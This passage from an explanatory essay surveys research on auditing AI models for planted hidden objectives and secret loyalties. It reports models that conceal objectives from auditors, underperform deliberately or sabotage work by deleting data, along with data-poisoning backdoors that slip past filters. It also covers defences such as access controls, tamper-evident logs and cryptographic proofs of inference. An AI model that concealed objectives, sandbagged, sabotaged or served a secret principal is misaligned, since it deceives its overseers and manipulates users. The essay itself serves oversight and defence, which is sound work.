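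Four teams investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had altered it. Only three could search a representative sample of its training data. The teams' access to the model itself also varied. After a period of free investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with access to the training data correctly identified the planted objective, and the team without it failed. The decisive step was finding the very small part of the data that described the reward models' flaws. A team could then read the full list of flaws or ask the model what it knew about them.

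The teams reached that data in several ways. Some interviewed the model and recorded its odd answers. When they asked it to rate its character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a private planning note for the model to continue, and it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes to find the planted objective. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features" that each tend to become active on a particular subject. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features it activated, and found one that responded to training documents about reward models' flaws.

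Anthropic later found that this result didn't require looking inside the model, because an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence found the documents equally well. The autoencoder did better than the search when the researchers started from a symptom, a recipe in which the model had added chocolate to an omelette. Searching for text similar to the recipe returned only other recipes, but the autoencoder features active while the model wrote it included some about reward models' flaws. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

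Only one team lacked the training data, so its failure may be due to the missing data, its members' skill, or both. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and adds that a few documents may not explain everything wrong with a real model. Still, outside auditors of ChatGPT or Grok also lack the training data, so they are in much the same position as the team that failed.

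### A replication and two more games

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Questioning was less likely to expose the objective in this model than in the original. The original model revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of attempts when made to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when made to continue a description of "the assistant". Both rates were almost zero in the replication.

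The researchers did find a trace of the objective inside the model, a feature that became active when the model exploited very different flaws, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. The feature also responds to chemistry terms, so an auditor could easily have overlooked it. No human teams took part, and the researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

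*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game from that month. One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. The auditors, a second group, could question the models, examine their internals and train them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that underperformed deliberately.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful game, again at Anthropic. Three of its five models sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. An automated auditing program called Petri held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A human researcher then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

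Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when Petri averaged thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for alarming or bizarre behaviour. But the game tested an easy case, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and a company that secretly favoured an advertiser would presumably take more care to hide it.

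### Scoring the auditors' tools

A game with a few human teams can't show which tools work best, because the teams can't repeat it once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model as the auditor. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditing agent investigates each version 16 times with each set of tools, then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

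| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, from many generated openings | 53.2% |
| Model continues a reply that others began, from many generated openings | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

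The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, although an auditor can't use them through an ordinary chat window. They rely on a second model to supply their openings. Without that help, the agent did no better than with chat alone, often because it hardly used the tools. Tools that examined or changed the model's internals did worse overall, partly because they created false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

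Success rates varied widely between models. In the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues say ordinary questions often failed to reveal some behaviours, including the loyalty to Russia. Flattery was much easier to find because it appeared in nearly every answer.

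In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write users' messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

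The scores probably overstate the agent's ability. It knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would accuse a clean one. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since an auditor who reported nine false suspicions along with one true one would have trouble persuading a regulator. But some failures may be due to the benchmark itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with an unaltered Qwen3-14B, and only seven showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to meet criteria set in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 of their Llama models show the behaviour more than the original does, but an agent can still fail because the behaviour is weak.

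#### Asking the model, and comparing it with the original

Two newer tools depend on access that developers have and outsiders usually lack. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small add-on that made all of them describe their own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to another model derived from the same original and ask that model what it has learned. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The best tool in a revised version of the benchmark scored 58.0%, so the add-on's lead may have almost disappeared.

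Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to the replicated model from Anthropic's game. With it, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from two, but never disclosed that it was trying to please reward models. An auditor would still have had to work out what connected the behaviours.

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested a detection tool on a small Llama model with a commercial objective, a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. The preference appeared when users asked about drinks and almost never otherwise. The tool attaches a very small add-on to the original model and trains the add-on to make the original imitate the suspect model. The add-on has too little capacity to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly copies the largest consistent one, and the imitation then mentions Fanta openly.

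Petri found the preference in 33% of sessions with the suspect model and in 100% with the imitation. For AuditBench's agent, the figures were 17% and 67%. At a 33% success rate, five sessions would have about an 87% chance of including at least one correct answer, but an auditor who didn't already suspect Fanta couldn't tell which answers were correct.

The gain was smaller for a planted fondness for owls, from 37% to 70% with Petri. Talaei and colleagues think the tool works especially well when the add-on resembles the method used to plant the bias, so it may do worse against other methods. The tool also requires the original model. A company that hires a contractor to adapt an open model could use the tool to check the work, but a ChatGPT user could not use it to check ChatGPT.

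### Secret loyalties in three Qwen models

The hidden objectives most relevant to covert adjustment are secret loyalties, which serve a particular principal. A secret loyalty must be caused intentionally, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by Kwon and colleagues, who also wrote *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). This definition would exclude an accident like the one xAI described in Grok 4.

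The summary also distinguishes loyalties by how often they operate and how much discretion they give the model. They range from a single password triggering one fixed action to the model looking for chances to help its principal in every conversation and choosing how to do so.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a loyalty that operates only in narrow circumstances. They used altered Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The altered models encouraged users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit a particular politician. Models of all three sizes did this in about 70% of suitable test conversations, but in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

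Auditors at five levels of knowledge then tried five questioning techniques, from direct questions to letting the model write both sides of a conversation. The table shows totals for each level, combining 30 attempts per technique on each of the three models.

| What the auditor knew | Detections in 450 attempts |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 |
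| The above, and the circumstances that trigger this loyalty | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and who the principal is | 21 (about 5%) |

It helped auditors to know whom the loyalty served, but not when it operated. Direct questions to the middle-sized model produced the best result, exposing the loyalty in 5 of 30 attempts. Petri also failed to distinguish loyal models from unaltered ones until it was given full information.

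At the fifth level, the auditor knew both the principal and the circumstances, and only had to confirm the loyalty. In Petri's conversations, the altered models showed loyal behaviour 40% to 50% of the time, but the smallest unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal 70% of the time. Without a comparison, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that an unaltered model had a planted loyalty.

Substituting other politicians gave a more useful comparison. With full information, the questioning techniques drew loyal behaviour from the middle-sized model in 18% of attempts when the questions named the real principal, and in 4% to 8% when they named one of four other politicians. If the model were simply willing to go along with extreme users, the rates should be about equal for all five politicians, so the difference suggests that it favours the real principal.

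#### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether a monitor could find the harmful examples in the training data. They drew 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column below shows how many harmful examples a random sample of 100 should contain on average.

| Harmful share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, harmful | Harmful examples expected in 100 |
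|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The monitor did much better than the questioning techniques, and using it didn't require knowing the principal. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But the samples were tiny, and the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the harmful examples in them. Text that encourages political violence is also easy to spot, whereas training conversations in which a chatbot recommends Fanta would look harmless. The researchers expect that more sophisticated attackers could evade this kind of check altogether.

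### Hidden intentions in deployed models

The case study in *Unknown Unknowns* looked for manipulative answers from three publicly available models in which nobody had planted an objective. The paper sorts such answers into ten categories, including commercial and political manipulation, false claims of authority, strategic vagueness and appeals to emotion. For each category, the researchers wrote five prompts likely to bring out the behaviour and gave them to the models. Every model produced at least one answer that human annotators assigned to the category being tested.

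This shows that such answers exist, but not how common they are or whether anyone intended them. Despite the name, the paper's "hidden intentions" can also arise by accident in training. In one example of commercial manipulation, a very small DeepSeek model wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet" when asked whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng cars. That could reflect a hidden preference for a Chinese brand, but it seems at least as likely that the small model muddled its words.

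The researchers needed labelled answers to test detectors, so they instructed two other models to write manipulative answers and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary ones. Simple classifiers often failed when a familiar kind of manipulation appeared in a new context. Language models did better as judges, but their performance depended on whether they were told what to look for.

| Judge | False alarms, category known | Missed, category known | False alarms, category unknown | Missed, category unknown |
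|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

When the judges were not told which category of manipulation to look for, o3 missed about half the manipulative answers and Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged two-thirds of the ordinary ones. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped somewhat. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-4.1, because it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulative answers. The test was easier than a real audit, since each manipulation was obvious and contained in a single answer.

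### Why most alarms would be false

Half the answers in that test were manipulative. In real use the share would probably be far smaller, which makes each alarm less trustworthy. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is affected, and a detector catches 90% of affected answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 answers:

- 100 are affected, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not affected, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

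Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or about 1.8%. *Unknown Unknowns* gives the general formula, in which π is the share of affected answers:

share of alarms that are right = (detection rate × π) ÷ (detection rate × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π))

Catching every affected answer would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only about 2%. The false alarm rate matters much more, and would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. With GPT-4.1's detection and false alarm rates when it didn't know the category, about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

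An auditor can also raise π by choosing better questions. If the auditor suspects a particular politician and asks only about matters in which that politician has a stake, perhaps one answer in five is affected. Then 82% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A reviewer could read those alarms in an afternoon, whereas the first auditor would have to read more than 50 flagged answers for each real case.

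### Do defenders have the advantage?

Kwon and colleagues consider secret loyalties a serious but addressable threat. Unlike a model that goes wrong by accident, a secretly loyal model must favour someone in particular, which they call "a distinct but tractable defensive foothold". Defenders can list the governments, companies and executives most likely to want such a model, write situations in which their interests are at stake, and repeat each test with a comparable name substituted. Both the Qwen results and the arithmetic of false alarms support this approach.

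An auditor with 50 possible principals and 40 possible triggering circumstances would still have 2,000 combinations to test, or 40,000 conversations at 20 per combination. Lamerton and Roger call a search through even a moderately broad set of possibilities computationally prohibitive, and suggest starting with the most likely suspects. According to the research agenda, a model may also recognise a test, and its ordinary knowledge of a politician may be hard to distinguish from loyalty to that politician.

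Planted objectives may not resemble real ones. Researchers usually add them to a finished model through brief extra training, which changes a small part of the model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely. For the same reason, tools that compare a model with its original version could perform better in these experiments than in practice.

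Auditors might also detect side effects of the extra training, such as damage to a model's other abilities, rather than the planted objective itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether an altered model keeps its general abilities as well as whether it shows the planted behaviour. According to its survey of earlier work, Anthropic's report on its game covered only the planted behaviour.

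Some political loyalties may be harder to find than commercial objectives because they can operate less often. The Qwen loyalty operated only with extreme users and a particular politician, so most audits had nothing to observe. A company selling influence over a chatbot's answers would need to affect many shoppers to earn much money, and each affected answer would give auditors another chance to notice. A political loyalty could stay inactive for years and still be valuable to whoever it serves if it worked once at the right moment. The Qwen experiment is therefore a better guide to rare political loyalties than to hidden advertising.

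The defenders' other advantages are access to the training data, the weights and the original model, but mainly the developer has that access. A LessWrong post, *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais*, considers the leaders of AI companies and state actors the most worrying principals, partly because senior executives can reach the training systems and bypass security and monitoring. If an executive were the principal, the people best equipped to search the model would work for that executive. Outside auditors would have only the questioning techniques that found nothing in the Qwen models until the auditors using them were told whom to suspect.

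## Access controls, change records and proof of which system is running

Auditors often fail to find a hidden objective in a finished model, so it makes sense to stop people from planting one. A company can limit who may change its systems and keep change records that nobody can secretly edit. It can also let outsiders check that the system answering them is the one the company has described.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers the internal controls in detail. It defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", but most of the controls it recommends work only against unauthorised changes, so they don't protect against a secret change that a chief executive has authorised.

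### Approval by more than one person

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that no single employee should be able to put a model into service. Several people would have to approve it, and someone independent would then check that the model on the servers is the one they approved. The same rule would apply to changes in training data and in the filters that clean it. Separation of duties extends this rule by preventing the person who writes a change from approving it, installing it or editing its record.

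These rules mainly stop an employee who acts alone, like the one who added an instruction about Musk and Trump to Grok's prompt in February 2025. xAI promised extra checks on such edits only after another incident in May. Reviewers are less likely to catch a change that looks innocent. They would notice a line that boosts the *Courier* by name, but they might approve a penalty for short articles without realising that it helps the *Courier* more than its rivals.

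The controls also slow ordinary work, and Banerjee and Aarne expect this to discourage companies from using them. A company could reduce the delay by requiring two people to add an instruction but letting one person remove it in an emergency.

Published security policies tend to focus on theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it said that two people had to authorise access to the model's weights. This also makes it harder for one employee to tamper with the weights, but it doesn't by itself protect the system prompt.

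### Records that nobody can quietly edit

A change log is of little use if the person who made a change can delete the entry. One safeguard is write-once storage, which lets people add and read data but not alter it. Another is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. Changing Wednesday's entry to match creates a mismatch with Thursday's, and so on. Someone who controlled the entire log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor.

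Banerjee and Aarne want the log to record who approved each deployment, what tests the company ran and how it intended the model to behave. The record of intended behavior is especially useful against covert adjustment, because an investigator can compare it with what the system does.

They also recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in service with that of the approved version. This would catch a "model swap", in which someone replaces the approved weights with an altered copy. The same check works for a system prompt, and an outside inspector, such as Oracle at TikTok's American service, could carry it out. Comparing hashes would not catch a preference that was already in the weights when the company approved them.

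Training is harder to record because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare. Investigators would ideally have a copy of the model from each step, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so copies from 100,000 steps would take up 200,000 terabytes. Keeping one copy per thousand steps would reduce that to 200 terabytes. Those copies could show roughly when a preference appeared, but not which data or instruction caused it.

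### Checks on training data

Hashes can show that nobody has altered a dataset since its approval, but not that it was clean when it was approved. Companies therefore also use filters to remove suspicious documents, and they can test a filter by planting bad documents that it should catch.

A training data filter has to be extremely accurate to keep out an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens, gave models of up to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. If a filter removes 99.9% of such documents, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many, or about 287 million tokens. That is less than 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that much larger models are just as easy to poison, and a broad commercial or political preference might take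 more examples than a response to one phrase.

An employee who can add documents after the filter has run needs only the original 250 documents. Hash checks work well here, because any addition changes the dataset's fingerprint. They don't help if the employee inserts the documents before approval and disguises them well. In the Phantom Transfer attack, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

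### Staff who report a change

Logs and approvals also let other employees know about a change, but one of them has to be willing to report it. Most of what outsiders know about the 2023 multiplier for Musk's posts came from people inside Twitter. Staff are more likely to report a change if they can do so anonymously, without losing their jobs, and to someone who doesn't answer to the person who ordered the change.

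California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. But it defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who revealed that a chatbot secretly favoured an advertiser would probably have to rely on other laws.

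### Orders from the top

None of these controls stops a change that the company's leaders want. If the owner orders a boost for a friend's newspaper, two engineers can still approve it, and the log will show a properly authorised change. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can also present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability.

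The controls make such an order riskier, because more people have to know about it and each approval leaves a record. Leaders can reduce that risk by giving the order aloud and having someone write a harmless reason in the log. They may also come to need fewer people to carry it out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a chief executive could use AI's research and hacking abilities to plant secret loyalties, which would leave fewer employees who could refuse or talk.

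In an earlier LessWrong post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee called the problem "very tractable" and thought the main obstacle was getting people to adopt known countermeasures. But the 2026 report describes all the defences it covers as significantly underdeveloped. The earlier view seems reasonable if the threat is a lone employee who edits a prompt, but too optimistic if it is an executive who can change the rules.

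### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes some checks on management. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
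- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The accord originally had no dates. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. But no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

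An auditor under the accord might never look for covert adjustment of a model's objectives. The risks listed in the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, though the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers more broadly to monitoring "the alignment of models around critical areas". The auditor assesses the company's controls, so if a company has no control against hidden political or commercial preferences, the auditor has nothing to assess on that subject. A model that secretly favours its owner could also pass a test for models that disobey their developers.

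The board committee matters most when orders come from the company's leaders, because it could hear about a problem without going through the chief executive. How much that helps depends on who chooses its members, especially at a company that one person controls.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored 16 companies on their 2023 commitments, using what they had made public. Scores averaged 53% overall but only 17% for the security of model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not tell.

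The government could also help detect changes made after testing. Its framework for reviewing new models reportedly keeps them in high-security environments for up to 30 days and logs access in detail (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). If officials recorded each model's hash, they could later check whether the company had released the same model, though this check would not detect a change to the system prompt.

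### How a company can prove which system answered

An outsider who doesn't trust a company has little reason to trust its logs either. Ordinary contracts don't solve this. An informal survey, dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, notes that they typically don't tie the model a customer pays for to the weights that actually run. A company could provide stronger evidence as follows:

1. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, system prompt and settings. If these are secret, it mixes in random data first, so that nobody can test guesses about them against the fingerprint.
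2. A user sends a question with a random number. The number prevents the company from reusing an old answer and fixes any random choices the model makes while writing.
3. The company runs the system and returns the answer.
4. It supplies evidence that the committed system produced this answer to this question. The evidence can be a mathematical proof or a signed statement from the chip that ran the model.
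5. The user's software checks the evidence against the published commitment.

The mathematical version is called a zero-knowledge proof if it convinces the user without revealing the weights or the prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the committed weights, x the question, r the random number and y the answer.

#### Why checking takes less work than running the model

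Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A checker can test a claimed product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a company claims that

| First matrix | Second matrix | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 51 |

The last number should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the columns of the second matrix: 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38. Multiplying the first matrix by these results gives 28 + 2 × 38 = 104 and 3 × 28 + 4 × 38 = 236. Combining the columns of the claimed product the same way gives 104 and 239. Since 236 and 239 differ, the claim is false.

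Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the standard method takes a billion individual multiplications, while this check takes about three million. The check misses an error only if the random numbers cancel it out, which is extremely unlikely when the checker draws them from a range of billions.

In this example, the checker can see the matrices. Sable uses a related test called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about billions of numbers to a claim about one random combination of them. The company then reveals the value of that combination, and the checker can verify it against the commitment.

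These proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, but ordinary AI chips round their results in ways that depend on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. The company therefore has to serve a whole-number version of its model, which is slightly different from the original. In Solberg's test, the two versions ranked the same next token first 86.3% of the time, and the whole-number version did almost as well as the original on two standard tests.

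### From Twitter's ranking to models with 400 billion parameters

In April 2023, soon after Twitter published much of its ranking code, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to verify its timeline. Twitter would commit to its ranking model and then prove that the scores came from that model, without revealing the weights or users' private data. X has since published more code and its working weights, but has not supplied such proofs.

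Proofs for language models were slow at first. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Solberg puts the proving time at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

By November 2026, researchers could handle much larger models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a different design that leaves the company's normal software unchanged.

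| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, about 16 billion active per token | By default, the next token after 1,024 others | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
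| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Random samples of the work | 450 seconds | 8 MiB |

The times are not directly comparable because the proofs cover different things and the researchers used different hardware. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights.

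A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. At public chip rental prices, it costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving a billion answers would cost $64 million a day for a service that produces that many daily, but outsiders don't need a proof of every answer. Suppose a company secretly uses a different prompt for 1% of its answers, and auditors demand proofs for 500 answers chosen at random after users have received them. The chance that at least one comes from the secret prompt is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the 500 proofs would cost $32. Proofs for a large commercial model would cost more, but probably not enough to make such spot checks impractical.

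Methods that need less computation give up some of this protection. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals only a path through the calculation. The proof takes milliseconds to produce, but it exposes the weights along that path. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of the model's internal activity that takes only 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Whoever checks the fingerprint needs a copy of the model, so this works for an open model that another company hosts but not for ChatGPT.

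Commercial use is at an early stage. Attestable, a company that offers proofs of this kind, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company described its benchmarks as alpha results on a single chip. No major chatbot appears to attach such proofs to its answers yet.

### Small changes that a proof can miss

Much of this research aims to catch companies that secretly run a cheaper model to save money. A covert adjustment may not reduce costs at all, and may change only a few words in the model's answers, such as the name of a recommended brand.

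Song's commitment covers hidden prompts, so a company that swapped in a different system prompt would fail the check. But the scheme tests only random samples of the work, and at its default settings a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. If a company altered 1% of the tokens, a random check of 105 tokens would miss every altered one about 35% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁵). A company that can discard failed proofs and try again would need about three attempts on average to pass. Song states that the scheme's guarantees do not cover such small tampering.

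FlashProve's default proof covers a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but doesn't require each one to be the model's top-ranked choice. That could let someone change a recommendation from one brand to another if the model assigned both a high probability. Sable checks each token exactly, so it is better suited to detecting covert adjustment, although its proofs are larger.

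### Hardware attestation and public logs

Hardware attestation avoids most of the computation that a mathematical proof requires. A chip calculates the hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the company committed to. The chip doesn't have to prove any individual calculation, so the model runs at close to its normal speed.

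Users then have to trust the chip. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and internal software, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as its power use. The guarantee also ties the service to particular graphics chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A commitment also needs to be public, because otherwise a company could show each user a different one. A user given an altered system would receive a commitment that matched it, and every check would pass. With a public log, all users see the same list of approved versions, so a secretly altered version must either appear there or fail the check.

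Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records its production software in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running software in that log. Researchers can download the software and examine it. Apple built the system to protect privacy, but the design also makes it harder to give selected users a different version unnoticed. Because Apple designs the chips, users still have to trust hardware from the company that runs the service.

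### The multiplier that every proof accepts

A proof doesn't show whether the committed system was fair to begin with. In the earlier example of the *Courier* article, the result of the check depends on whether someone added the hidden multiplier before or after the commitment.

| Multiplier | Score used in the feed | Score from the committed system | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never added | 0.30 | 0.30 | Passes |
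| Added after the commitment | 0.45 | 0.30 | Fails |
| Already in the committed system | 0.45 | 0.45 | Passes |

In the last case, the company can prove for years that it calculated the boosted score correctly without revealing the multiplier, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the formula.

A commitment that covers only part of the system leaves another gap. Someone could boost the article just as much by raising its predicted reply probability, and the check would still pass if the commitment covers the formula but not the model that makes the prediction. Similarly, a chatbot can run exactly as committed while its search tool leaves out a competitor's website. Song's scheme does not guarantee that outside tools return true results.

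### Combining proofs with audits

While an audit can show what a system favours, it takes a separate proof to show that users are still getting the system the auditors examined. Suppose auditors inspect a feed's code, settings and list of boosted accounts in January and find nothing improper. If the public log shows no change until 3 March, proofs can extend that finding to the feeds users saw in February, but the auditors need to inspect the system again after the change.

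Auditing could become unmanageable if every update required a full audit, because some companies update their systems every day. Companies could instead commit separately to the model, the ranking weights, the system prompt and any list of named accounts or websites. When only the model changes, the auditors' findings about the list remain valid. A company testing several versions would have to log each one and tell users which version they received.

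The log would also help auditors who have only black-box access. They would know the exact date of each change, so they could concentrate their questions on the days before and after it instead of searching months of measurements for a structural break.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also let a company prove that its committed model achieved a certain score on an auditor's test without handing over the weights. They might eventually let it prove which data it used for training, which would help auditors because access to that data was so useful in Anthropic's auditing game. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the operations the method covers took about 131 seconds for a challenge of only 512 tokens, whereas a full training run can use trillions.

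If the auditors miss a secret loyalty in the weights, the proofs will still pass. But if someone discovers the loyalty later, the commitment prevents the company from substituting a clean model and claiming to have run it all along. Together with the log and any stored proofs, the commitment would also help investigators work out when the disloyal model was in service and which answers came from it.
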